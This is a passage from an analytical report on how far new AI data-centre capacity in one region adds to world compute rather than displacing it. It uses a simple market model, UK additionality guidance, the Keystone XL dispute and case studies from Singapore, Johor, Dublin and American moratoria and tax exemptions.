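Now suppose a government funds a computing cluster but opens no new sites. It has to buy chips and rent space in the same market as everyone else. If the cluster uses B gigawatts and the world gains x, other users give up B − x, because the price they face has risen by d(B − x). That rise has to cover the higher cost of chips and sites, which is (s + c)x:

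d(B − x) = (s + c)x, so **x/B = d/(s + c + d)**.

A region can also bring both, by opening R gigawatts of sites and paying to fill them. It then competes with the rest of the world only for chips. Sites and users elsewhere both shrink by R − x, and the balance is

cx − s(R − x) = d(R − x), so **x/R = (s + d)/(s + c + d)**.

The displaced share in this last case, c/(s + c + d), is the fraction of the new capacity that others give up because the region took their chips.

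In all three results, c appears only in the denominator, so the additional share shrinks towards zero as c grows. If chip output can't respond at all, neither new sites nor public money adds anything. Europe 2031's claim about the world total corresponds to this case in the model. If a region built chip factories instead of data centres, its additional share would be c/(s + c + d), which rises with c.

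| s, c, d | Situation | Sites only | Buyers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 1 | Chips are scarce | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 3, 5, 2 | Chips are tight and sites are slow | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 7, 2, 1 | Power is scarce and chipmakers have room to expand | 70% | 10% | 80% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have published measured values of s, c or d for AI compute. Estimating them is a little easier because only their ratios matter. An analyst needs to know whether another gigawatt of chips would add twice or ten times as much to the price as another gigawatt of sites, but not how many cents it would add.

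Economists usually report elasticities, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. The slope is the price divided by the product of the elasticity and the quantity, so for the same elasticity, the more expensive input has the larger slope. If chips made up two-thirds of the cost of a running gigawatt and sites one-third, and both had the same elasticity, c would be twice s. A region that brought only sites would then have an additional share of at most a third, even if users would take any amount of computing at the current price. The share can be well above a third only if the supply of sites responds much less to price than the supply of chips does, as in the 70% case.

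### Where the model fails

The formulas only work for small changes, because the slopes change as the market moves, for example once all the idle chips have been installed. A 50 GW buildout is bigger than the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, so no single set of slopes could describe it. An analyst can partly solve this by splitting the buildout into steps of a few gigawatts and choosing new slopes for each.

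Long-term contracts delay the response to higher chip prices. Nvidia has already reserved most of TSMC's most advanced wafers through 2027, so few of them would change customers if chip prices rose today. During that period, it matters more whether companies with chips already on order put them in the new region or where they had planned.

If buyers in a region need an American export licence for advanced chips and officials refuse it, the region's sites stay empty and its additionality is zero, however scarce sites are elsewhere. The formula would be badly wrong in this case because it assumes that anyone who pays the market price gets the chips.

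Rationing causes a similar problem. In a shortage, sellers may keep prices steady and choose which customers to serve first, so the analyst must find out who is next in the queue. If a region moves ahead of another buyer for a fixed number of chips, it displaces that buyer one for one. But if the chips are already in a warehouse waiting for power, the region's sites displace nobody. A queue also means that d is close to zero, because the waiting customers would buy more at today's price, so a government that joins the queue with public money adds almost nothing.

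### Why the time horizon matters

For a year or two, chip output is nearly fixed, so c is high. Over a longer period, firm orders (those with a deposit or a purchase guarantee) can justify new factories, so c falls. An announcement that a region hopes to host 10 GW by 2031 is unlikely to persuade a memory maker that has been through several gluts to build one.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably how far c falls, because there seems to be no published estimate of how AI chip output responds to firm orders over several years. Europe 2031's argument from current chip output is convincing for 2027 but weaker for a date five years away, because manufacturers could have raised their maximum output by then. Even then, the limit on lithography machines is a good reason to expect c to stay high, unless AI companies outbid other buyers for more of the machines' output.

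Sites also become easier to add over time, because developers elsewhere eventually get their grid connections. A longer horizon can therefore raise or lower the additional share for a region that brings only sites. Suppose s, c and d are (1, 2, 1) in the long run. If they started at (1, 8, 1), the share rises from 10% to 25%, because chipmakers have expanded. If they started at (7, 2, 1), it falls from 70% to 25%, because sites have become easier to add in other regions. For a region that brings only buyers, the share rises from 10% to 25% in both cases.

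Since the share changes from year to year, it is best to add up the years. Say a region opens 10 GW of sites, and 10% of it is additional in the first two years and 25% in the next three. Over five years, the world gains

10 GW × (2 years × 10% + 3 years × 25%) = 9.5 gigawatt-years,

or 19% of the 50 that the region supplies. An estimate for the first year alone would give 10%, and one for the last year 25%.

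Any head start on the displaced capacity counts too. If a is the additional share (constant, for simplicity), T the number of years counted and h the head start in years, then

gain in gigawatt-years = aRT + (1 − a)Rh.

The earlier example that came to 22 gigawatt-years uses R = 10, a = 30%, T = 5 and h = 1.

Opening a site early gives a head start only if its chips would otherwise have been waiting for power. If chips are scarce, the ones that fill the site come from another site that was also ready for them, and the head start, h, is zero. Months spent waiting are lost for good, because a chip becomes outdated just as quickly when idle as when running.

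If power takes longer to arrive in the new region, h is negative, and a small delay can cancel the gain. With an additional share of 10%, a 10 GW region adds 1 GW, or 5 gigawatt-years over five years. A delay of just under seven months to the other 9 GW would cancel that.

### Deadweight and displacement in government appraisal

British officials have long had to judge whether subsidised housing, business parks and training schemes are additional. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for local growth and housing projects in England, counts an activity as additional if it would not otherwise have happened, or would have happened later, on a smaller scale or outside the target area. The location criterion suits local projects, but an estimate of the world total has to leave it out.

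The guide gives two reasons why a project might add less than it seems to. Deadweight is what would have happened without the project. Displacement is what the project takes away from others in the target area. A subsidised business can take customers from its competitors, or it can use up labour, land or capital that they need. The guide calls the second form factor market displacement, and it occurs when a new data centre takes scarce chips.

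The current guidance from the UK housing ministry, MHCLG, updated in February 2026, combines the two:

additionality = (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement).

If a region subsidises 10 GW, and companies would have opened 4 GW of that in the same region anyway, deadweight is 40%. If displacement is 70% for the other 6 GW, the additional share is 60% × 30% = 18%, and the world gains 1.8 GW. The market model only covers displacement, so an analyst who applied it to all 10 GW would report a gain of 3 GW, wrongly including capacity that would have opened without the subsidy.

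Estimates of displacement depend heavily on the size of the target area, so a project could add a lot locally but almost nothing nationally. The Homes and Communities Agency reports displacement rates for City Challenge, an English urban renewal programme. For its development projects, evaluators put displacement at 17% within the funded areas, 38% across the local district, 71% across the county and 91% across the UK.

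The 91% figure shouldn't be applied to AI data centres, because the agency attributes it to the programme's purpose, which was mainly to redistribute activity rather than remove major supply constraints. But the pattern probably does apply. A European government that looks for displacement only within Europe will find little of it if the chips would otherwise have gone to Texas. MHCLG's guidance gives the example of an aerospace manufacturer that says it will invest abroad unless it gets a government loan. For simplicity, the example treats the investment as fully additional for the UK. If the manufacturer is telling the truth, the investment isn't additional for the world, because it would have happened abroad anyway.

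As a rule of thumb, MHCLG also expects more displacement from policies that subsidise demand for housing than from policies that support supply, because subsidising buyers adds homes only once higher prices lead someone to build. A second rule is to expect more displacement in an economic upswing, when a new project competes with existing plans for the same resources. AI is in a very strong upswing, so the second rule suggests low additionality today. The first is harder to apply, because when chips are the scarce input, a new data centre mostly adds to demand for them, even though it looks like supply.

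For housing policies, MHCLG suggests 0 to 25% additionality where the focus is on demand and the market failure is weak, and more than 75% where a scheme makes an otherwise unviable site usable in a place with no other usable sites. The Homes and Communities Agency has a scale for displacement in steps of 25 percentage points. But it calls default values "not adequate" if the analyst uses them without considering where they came from and whether they fit, and it prefers surveys or modelling designed for the project. It also warns that its method covers one market at a time, and that appraisers often leave out the effects of changing prices. The terms s, c and d are meant to capture those effects.

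When additionality is very uncertain, MHCLG suggests calculating a switching value, the additionality at which a policy's benefits equal its costs. An analyst can similarly calculate what share of new capacity would have to be additional to bring a given level of AI capability forward by, say, a month, and then judge whether a share that high is plausible.

### The Keystone XL dispute

Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline to carry 830,000 barrels a day of crude, mostly from Canada's oil sands, towards refineries on the US Gulf Coast. In June 2013, President Obama said he would approve it only if it did not "significantly exacerbate the problem of carbon pollution". The decision then seemed to depend on whether producers would extract the oil even without the pipeline.

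The State Department concluded in January 2014 that they probably would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Keystone XL*, the department estimated that producing and burning the pipeline's oil would emit 147 to 168 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, but that the net increase would be only 1.3 to 27.4 million. The net figure is small because the department assumed that refineries would otherwise have used the same amount of other heavy crude. It includes only the extra emissions from oil-sands crude, which takes more energy to extract and refine.

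Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute thought this left out the effect on world oil consumption. Their working paper, *Greenhouse gas emissions implications of the Keystone XL pipeline* (2013), compared three cases, in which all, half or none of the pipeline's oil would reach the market by other routes if the pipeline were not built. If none would, the pipeline lowers the world oil price by less than 1%, but this raises consumption by 510,000 barrels a day, or 62% of the pipeline's capacity. If half would, the increase in consumption is about half as large. This is the same calculation as MHCLG's formula, with 50% deadweight and 38% displacement.

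Erickson and Lazarus published a revised version in 2014, *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*. Its main result, as reported in Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*, was that each extra barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. Emissions could then rise by as much as 110 million tonnes a year, four times the State Department's upper estimate.

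The 0.6 comes from a simpler version of the market model above. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the general formula in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, a paper on retiring oil wells. Oil has one supply curve and one demand curve, so the result depends only on how steep each of them is. In the notation used here, it is s/(s + d), the sites-only formula with c set to zero. With elasticities, it becomes

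additional share = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

ignoring the minus sign on demand. Erickson and Lazarus used 0.13 for supply and 0.2 for demand, and 0.2 ÷ 0.33 is about 0.6.

Prest and colleagues argue that when oil leaves the market, other producers do not fully replace it. Full replacement could only happen if consumers ignored the price completely or if the price never moved. By their central estimates, retiring a barrel cuts emissions by 40 to 50% of what the barrel would have caused. They add that the question is hard to settle with data because nobody can observe which well somewhere else pumps more oil in response. Data centres present the same problem, since nobody can observe the one that a company decided not to build in Texas.

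Complete displacement is an equally extreme assumption for chips, since it requires c to be infinite. But over a year or two, it is much closer to the truth for chips than for oil.

In the oil market, a government can avoid displacement by cutting supply and demand by the same amount, which leaves the price unchanged. Resources' *Partners, Not Rivals* explains that cutting supply alone raises the price and encourages production elsewhere, while cutting demand alone lowers the price and encourages consumption elsewhere. A region that brings both sites and buyers for AI compute does not avoid displacement, because it still has to take chips from a shared supply.

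In *A New Keystone XL Paper is Probably Wrong*, Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, made three objections to the 2014 paper. The first was that Saudi Arabia and other large producers might cut their own output to support the price, which would reduce the effect on consumption. He found it implausible that they would offset all the Canadian oil, as the State Department's figure implied, and even less plausible that they wouldn't react at all. He therefore treated the two estimates as lower and upper bounds, and guessed that the truth was much closer to the lower one.

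A handful of companies make nearly all advanced processors and memory. They are not a cartel like OPEC, but each knows that expanding too far will lower its own prices. If they limit expansion for that reason, c is higher than we would estimate from the cost of new factories alone.

Levi's second objection was that the 0.13 elasticity came from an especially steep part of one consultancy's supply curve. With an elasticity of 0.6, which the paper also tested, the formula gives 0.25 barrels, less than half the original estimate.

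Levi's third objection is probably the most useful for AI compute. According to the State Department, the pipeline would substantially change extraction only if oil cost about $65 to $75 a barrel. At higher prices, producers could afford to send their oil by rail, and at lower prices, many projects would fail even with the pipeline. Levi puts the elasticity of supply at about 1 in the $65 to $75 range, which makes the supply curve much flatter there. So Erickson and Lazarus had combined a pipeline effect that applies at $65 to $75 with a steep supply curve that applies at higher prices.

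An analyst of AI compute could easily make the same mistake of combining slopes from different situations, when all three have to come from the same one. In 2025, there was evidence of chips waiting for power, which supports a large s. If that were still true, chipmakers would have trouble selling more chips, and c would matter less. Later signs of a chip shortage support a large c, but in a shortage some powered sites have no chips, so s should be small.

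In their reply, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) defended using a simple model on the grounds that readers can see and change its assumptions. They also tried an elasticity of 0.85, their own reading of the curve at the lower oil price, and still estimated emissions of up to 54 million tonnes a year, about half their original figure but twice the State Department's. The formula suggests that the additional share fell further, from 0.6 to 0.19. Emissions presumably fell less because oil-sands crude is dirtier than the oil it replaces, which adds emissions even if total consumption doesn't rise.

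Oil prices fell faster than either side expected. Levi, in *The Most Important Part of the Keystone XL Environmental Impact Statement*, had thought a price of $65 to $75 even less likely than the State Department did. A year later, oil was so much cheaper that the Environmental Protection Agency asked the department to revisit its conclusion (CBS News, *EPA: Keystone XL's Climate Impacts Need To Be Revisited*). The pipeline company disagreed (Lazenby, 2015, *TransCanada disagrees with EPA argument regarding Keystone XL pipeline*). The Obama administration rejected the pipeline in November 2015, partly because approval would undermine American leadership on climate. The Trump administration approved it in 2017 using the same 2014 analysis and no new data.

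### When many regions build at once

The State Department found that approving or denying "any one crude oil transport project" was unlikely to change extraction much. This could be true of each pipeline and railway, because the others would carry the oil, but blocking all of them could still make a difference. Levi noted that Keystone XL would matter only if the other pipelines failed too.

If ten regions each open 10 GW of AI data centres and 10% of that capacity is additional, each region adds 1 GW. Each might reasonably treat its 1 GW as negligible, but together they add 10 GW, a third of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026.

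The gap can be larger when capacity comes in big steps. Suppose chipmakers will build a new factory that can supply 15 GW once they have firm orders for an extra 30 GW. They expect to fill the rest of the orders with chips they would have sold elsewhere. Five regions each order 10 GW. If any one withdraws, orders fall from 50 GW to 40 GW and the factory still goes ahead. So each region can truthfully say its own order changed nothing, although there would be no factory without the five orders.

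A region can easily overlook its effect on chip supply because chipmakers plan from forecasts of total demand. By the time the region appraises a buildout, manufacturers may already have included its likely orders in their plans. That supply will then exist whatever the region decides, but some of it exists because manufacturers expected this region and others like it to buy.

A region usually doesn't know how many others will order, so it should allow for the chance that its own order tips the balance. In this example, 10 GW is a third of the 30 GW needed for a factory. If the region has no idea how close the other orders are to the threshold, its chance of triggering the factory is about one in three, and its expected contribution is 5 GW. (Whether a region is to blame for something others would have done anyway is a separate, moral question.)

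An analyst should say whether an estimate covers one region, taking the other regions' plans as given, or all regions together. If five regions each claimed all 15 GW of new chips from the same factory, their estimates would add up to 75 GW.

When several regions offer only powered sites, their combined effect is more likely to be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Each new region makes sites less scarce, which lowers s for the next. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf could each be right that their spare power would put idle chips to work, but they may all be counting the same chips.

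## What happened when regions blocked or subsidised data centres

Policy changes sometimes come close to an experiment on whether data-centre capacity is added or only moved. If a government stops approving data centres and the missing capacity soon appears in a neighbouring region, that capacity was easy to move. A buildout in the first region would probably have taken most of its capacity from the neighbour. Tax exemptions, which are meant to attract data centres, offer a similar test in the opposite direction.

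Data-centre capacity has grown almost everywhere in the past decade, so growth in a region next to one that restricted data centres doesn't prove that projects moved there. Stronger evidence would be the same companies moving, or the neighbour gaining about as much capacity as the restricted region loses.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. Its data centres had a capacity of about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to Gan (2022), *Written reply to PQ on data centres*. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that the city had added roughly 150 MW a year before the pause.

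Singapore's government lifted the pause in 2022 but kept choosing projects itself. It awarded about 80 MW to four operators in July 2023 (Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023)). In August 2026 it provisionally allocated another 200 MW to four of more than 20 proposals (Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second Data Centre* (2026)). The two rounds total about 280 MW in seven years, less than two years of growth at the old rate.

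Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway from Singapore, reportedly had 10 MW of running data-centre capacity around 2020 (Mallesons, *Can the data centre goldrush go green*). By January 2025 it had 397 MW, compared with 1,072 MW in Singapore (DC Byte, *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone*, 2025). By mid-2025 Johor had 487 MW (DC Byte, *SIJORI Growth Triangle*, 2025).

Figures for 2026 come from other firms, which may count differently. Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) gives 1,110 MW for the first half of the year. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that planned projects would increase capacity eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies about 875 MW in July.

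These numbers allow a rough test of whether Johor gained what Singapore lost. At its old growth rate of 150 MW a year, Singapore would have added about 450 MW between the end of 2021 and January 2025. It added about 70 MW, a shortfall of around 380 MW, and Johor then had 397 MW. The match is partly luck, because the 2021 figure is a round number and the old growth rate is only a guess at what Singapore would have done. The two figures no longer matched by mid-2026, when Singapore's shortfall had grown to perhaps 600 MW and Johor had between 875 and 1,110 MW.

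There is also direct evidence that companies moved. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, is developing a campus in Johor that can grow to 200 MW. Singapore turned away more than 16 data-centre proposals in its latest round, and the rating agency Fitch expects much of that demand to go to Johor.

But most of Johor's computing capacity seems to serve one Chinese company, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Industry and government sources in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* estimate that it leases about 90% of the state's capacity. US export controls have stopped Chinese companies from importing advanced American chips directly since 2022, so they reportedly rented them in South-East Asia instead. EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped benefit Johor* dates the start of Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, which is equally consistent with the export controls and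 with Singapore's pause.

The 90% figure may be too high. Microsoft and Oracle have also invested in Johor, and a source familiar with DayOne, one of the larger operators there, told The Straits Times that TikTok accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's 2.3 GW of bookings. TikTok has a headquarters in Singapore, and the same source said it uses DayOne's sites for ordinary processors rather than AI. Some of that capacity could well have gone to Singapore if its government had allowed it. Capacity that exists because of American export controls also moved, but from China.

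Singapore's pause on new data centres could explain a few hundred megawatts of capacity in Johor, but it probably explains much less of the growth since 2025. Checking whether Johor slowed down once Singapore reopened would be a clearer test, but Singapore never reopened enough to make that possible.

Singapore's three-year pause on approvals seems to have delayed capacity by less than three years. Approvals stopped in 2019, but companies kept finishing the projects that already had them. JLL lists three that opened in 2021, a Google site that opened in August 2022, and a Meta site due in 2023. Developers therefore had about three years to find land in Johor before new sites stopped opening in Singapore. If 400 MW opened in Johor a year later than it would have in Singapore, users lost 0.4 gigawatt-years of capacity.

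Johor is now reaching its own limits. Late in 2025 it banned two kinds of data centre that use extreme amounts of water. In late October 2026 Malaysia's government had not yet decided on 24 new applications because it first wanted to check whether there was enough electricity, according to Malaysiakini's *24数据中心申请暂未拍板，政府将先确保电水充足* (2026). In November the United States blacklisted a Singapore-based chip cloud company and six related entities, three of them in Malaysia. A former project manager told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen".

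An analyst at the property firm Savills had expected some of the investment to move on to Thailand. But The Thaiger's *Thailand pauses data-centre approvals while it writes new minimum standards* reports that Thailand stopped both approvals and construction in September. As more governments block data centres, developers have a harder time finding somewhere else to build.

### Dublin

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said that a moratorium wasn't appropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* explains that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. A new policy replaced the criteria on 12 December 2025, so a developer who wanted a new connection in 2021 had to wait about four years to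 apply under workable rules.

Almost all of Ireland's data centres are in greater Dublin, which had about 1,150 MW in operation in mid-2025, according to Mondaq's *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*. Data centres' electricity use nationwide kept rising under the restrictions, from 6,973 GWh in 2024 to 7,663 GWh in 2025 (Business News This Week's *Ireland Data Centre Expansion*), or from an average load of about 795 MW to about 875 MW. By June 2026 the load was about 1,000 MW, according to elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones*.

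The growth presumably came from companies that already had connection agreements and were still filling their buildings. So the consumption figures can't show how much capacity Ireland lost, because they include four years of growth that the regulator had in effect already allowed.

It is also unclear whether developers built the blocked projects in another country, built them later, or gave up. An industry lobbyist said in October 2026 that grid delays still deter developers from investing in Ireland (The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026)). This is probably true, even though he has an interest in saying it. But it doesn't show what those developers did instead. Singapore has one obvious neighbour with spare land, so extra capacity in that neighbour was easy to spot. A company that Dublin turned away could choose among many European countries, and a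 few hundred megawatts spread across them would be too little to notice in the totals. Dublin is therefore equally weak evidence for and against relocation.

The new policy lets large data centres connect to the grid again, but a site of 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) or more must provide enough new generation or storage to cover all of its own demand. It can't draw more power from the grid until that plant is connected. Within six years, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity. Gas turbines have a backlog of several years, so some Irish projects may end up waiting for turbines instead of a grid connection, and competing for them with developers in Texas.

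Grid stability has since become a separate limit. On 6 June 2026, a fault at one Dublin substation caused data centres to disconnect within moments, cutting demand on the grid by about 480 MW, more than half of what data centres were using. EirGrid, the grid operator, thinks its system can safely handle about 900 MW of data-centre load, slightly less than it already has. Rules that took effect in late October require data centres to stay connected through such faults and restrict the demand of sites that can't.

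### The American moratoria of 2026

At least 100 American localities had approved pauses on new data centres by July 2026, and at least 15 states had considered doing so, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Few of the pauses aim to slow AI down, and residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise.

In the summer of 2026, New York became the first state to act when its governor ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more. Maine's legislature had passed a bill to halt projects of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She wrote that she would have signed it if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay (Urwin, 2026, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*).

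It is too early to measure how New York's pause affects capacity. A large data centre takes one to two years to build, so a permit the state withholds in late 2026 affects capacity in 2028. Singapore had a similar lag. If the pause ends on time, the state might lose a year of openings, or less if developers use the year to finish designs and order equipment.

A moratorium in Virginia would be a much bigger test, because Northern Virginia hosts about 13% of the world's operating data-centre capacity. In January a state delegate introduced a bill to stop new applications there until July 2028. Developers could fairly easily replace a blocked site in upstate New York with one in Pennsylvania, but they would struggle to relocate all of Northern Virginia's growth.

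Projects blocked in other states often move to Texas, or at least analysts assume they would. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state finishes auditing the queue. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) describes a queue of about 1,800 projects with requests totalling 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand.

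Most of the projects in the Texas queue can't be real, because the queue is larger than the 373 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for AI data centres worldwide in 2031. The state surveyed 377 of the companies, and only 28 replied. If the audit removes speculative applications, the serious ones could connect sooner than they would have without the freeze. But the freeze had no published end date when Abbott ordered it, and if the audit takes a long time, developers lose the most obvious alternative to building in other states.

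The queue also shows why counts of cancelled projects are poor evidence. A developer who needs one data centre may apply in several places and keep the application that moves fastest. When the others fail, opponents can claim several victories even though the developer still builds the data centre it needed. To identify the serious applications, an analyst would have to know which ones had land, money, a customer and a place in the queue for chips, and developers rarely disclose all of that.

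Delays are more common than cancellations and easier to count. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025. Causes included residents' objections, grid connections and equipment. A three-month delay to a 1 GW site reduces worldwide computing by 0.25 gigawatt-years if its chips sit unused until it opens, but by little if they are used at another site in the meantime.

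AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes the clearest American example of relocation, a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved just across the state line. It cites a news report on a $20 billion data centre that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is building in Mississippi. The institute raises the case because people in Memphis still breathe the same air.

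xAI also kept its existing data centre in Memphis, so part of the Mississippi project may be an expansion that would have needed a second site anyway. Even if all of it moved, it moved to the next state, with the same owner and presumably the same chips. That is displacement of close to 100%, and it shows only that one company with plenty of money could find another site within driving distance.

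### Tax exemptions in Virginia

For subsidies, the question is how much of the capacity would have come anyway. Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment for more than a decade. In 2019 the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated that 90% of the investment by companies that used the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

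Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reached a far lower figure for incentives in general. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), he reviewed about 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive it.

The estimates differ partly because Bartik combines studies of many industries and scales their results to an incentive of typical size, while JLARC looked at one industry with an unusually large incentive. A typical incentive is small compared with what a factory spends on wages, land and transport, and many companies have strong reasons to stay near their workers or customers. Data centres have less reason to, because they employ few people and deliver their product over cables. Their tax savings are also large. Sales tax in Northern Virginia was 6%, so an exempt company that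 buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and it saves again each time it replaces them. If two states have similar land and power, a saving of that size can easily determine where a company builds, especially when the other state already offers it.

The methods also have different weaknesses. JLARC's 90% relied heavily on a judgement about how data-centre companies choose sites. The people who know most about that work for the companies, and they want to keep the exemption. Bartik's studies avoid this problem because they mostly compare places or companies statistically. But fair comparisons are hard to find, since states often offer incentives where they expect growth anyway. Few of the studies are about data centres, either. Virginia's true figure could be well below 90% and still far above Bartik's range. Northern Virginia had a dense fibre network and an established industry before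 most of its competitors, and these would have kept some companies there without the exemption.

The dispute matters less for the world total than it seems to, because neither estimate covers whether the capacity would otherwise have been built elsewhere. Suppose companies open 10 GW in Virginia under the exemption. JLARC's estimate implies that 9 GW of it came because of the exemption, while Bartik's implies between 0.2 and 2.5 GW. If that capacity would otherwise have gone to Ohio or Georgia, the United States gains nothing under either estimate.

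The higher figure is a sign of more displacement. Companies respond strongly to a 6% saving when they have other places that are nearly as good, and those companies are the most likely to build elsewhere if Virginia withdraws the offer. When a government quotes 90% to show that its subsidy works, it is also giving evidence that the world would lose little capacity without its data centres. In the terms of British government appraisal, the figure implies that deadweight is only 10%, but it does not measure displacement.

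Exemptions could increase the number of servers worldwide if many states offer them. They would then no longer influence which state a company picks, but would lower the price of servers installed in the US by several percent. Companies would buy more servers at that price if suppliers could provide them. In a chip shortage, the discount mostly lets American buyers outbid others for the same chips.

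### The dispute over a national moratorium

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House. It would pause AI data centres that have a peak load above 20 MW and certain high-performance equipment, as well as sites that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill had made little progress by late July, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a separate national moratorium.

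Supporters of a federal pause give two reasons. Sanders argues that AI is advancing too quickly for Congress and that a pause would let lawmakers catch up, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, which opposes the bill. AI Now Institute argues that developers respond to local bans by moving to districts with weaker protections, as in Memphis, so only a federal pause would give states time to write rules.

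Critics say the same thing would happen between countries. Depp writes that demand persists after a government prohibits a data centre and that the facility "simply goes elsewhere". Others worry about losing ground to China. The Cato Institute warns that developers of advanced AI might have to move to regions that have the data centres, and that a moratorium could derail innovation. These two warnings are in tension, because a moratorium would seriously slow innovation only if the work were hard to move. If the work can move abroad quickly and cheaply, AI development continues at about the same pace, and America loses jobs and tax revenue.

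AI Now's position is more consistent than it may look. It assumes that a project can easily leave a city but not the country. This could be true, because how easily a project can leave an area depends on the area's size.

Singapore used to add about 150 MW of data-centre capacity a year. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the neighbouring state of Johor added between 390 and 620 MW, roughly three to four times as much, so it could absorb everything Singapore turned away. The United States is adding about 20 GW in 2026, out of perhaps 26 GW worldwide. All other countries together are adding about 6 GW, and they would have to add more than four times as much in the same year to replace American growth.

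If the United States opened nothing for a year and other countries managed to triple their additions to 18 GW, they would replace 12 of the 20 GW lost, leaving the world 8 GW short. If they only doubled their additions, they would replace 6 GW, leaving it 14 GW short. The example is too harsh in one respect, since a real law would probably let some projects finish. American openings would then decline over a year or two, giving other countries some of the warning that Johor had.

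In the market model, blocking sites has an equal and opposite effect to opening them, so the world loses s/(s + c + d) of what the region blocks. If Singapore blocks sites, s is low because the next site elsewhere costs barely more than the last one, and the loss might be 10%. The loss could approach 70% if the United States blocks them, because other countries would soon run out of sites with power and s would rise steeply.

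Other countries have less room for data centres in practice than on paper. Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW, more than the United States adds in a year. But only 55 had begun operating by November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), and Johor, which has most of the country's data centres, had 602 MW under construction in the first half of the year. Ireland now requires new sites to provide their own power stations, and Thailand has stopped building. The Gulf has money and energy, but Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres there in March, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

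Singapore and Dublin are also poor guides to a national moratorium because their restrictions began in 2019 and 2021, when most data centres held ordinary servers and a developer could order the same machines for any country. We can learn something from these cases about s, the difficulty of finding another site, but not about how chipmakers respond when demand changes, because neither place was a large enough buyer for chipmakers to notice.

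The current shortage of chips makes small restrictions even less important. If New York blocks a site, the chips meant for it go to the next customer in the queue, and the number running worldwide doesn't change as long as that customer has power. A national moratorium could end the shortage, because chips for 8 or 14 GW would have nowhere to run and American cloud companies would have less reason to order more. They might keep buying if they expected the pause to be short, and install the stored chips when it ended, but the bill has no end date. If chipmakers concluded that the pause would last for years, they would postpone new factories, and the world would have fewer chips even after Congress lifted it.

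How much this would slow AI depends on who gives up capacity. For the first year or so, the largest developers could keep growing by renting American capacity that now serves ordinary businesses, so supporters who hope to slow frontier AI might have to wait longer than the fall in construction suggests. The developers could also rent data centres in Canada or Norway and keep their researchers in San Francisco.

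A moratorium in the United States would give China little extra compute, because American export controls prevent most of the displaced chips from legally going there. In November 2026 Washington was also tightening control over Chinese companies' access through South-East Asia. But China would keep adding its own compute at the present rate while the United States added none, so the American lead would shrink by as much as China could build.

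## How much faster AI progress goes with more computing capacity

A developer can turn extra computing capacity into better AI in five ways. It can train larger models on more data. It can run more experiments to find out which ideas are worth using. It can do more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It can run more copies of its own AI agents to write code and do research. Or it can serve more customers and spend the revenue on more chips. Larger training runs use a small part of the compute, though they get most of the attention.

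### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion of that to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference, based on press reports about documents shown to investors. Its researchers estimated that renting the chips for all the final training runs behind OpenAI's releases would cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D compute spending (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). They estimated that GPT-4.5's final run, for example, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

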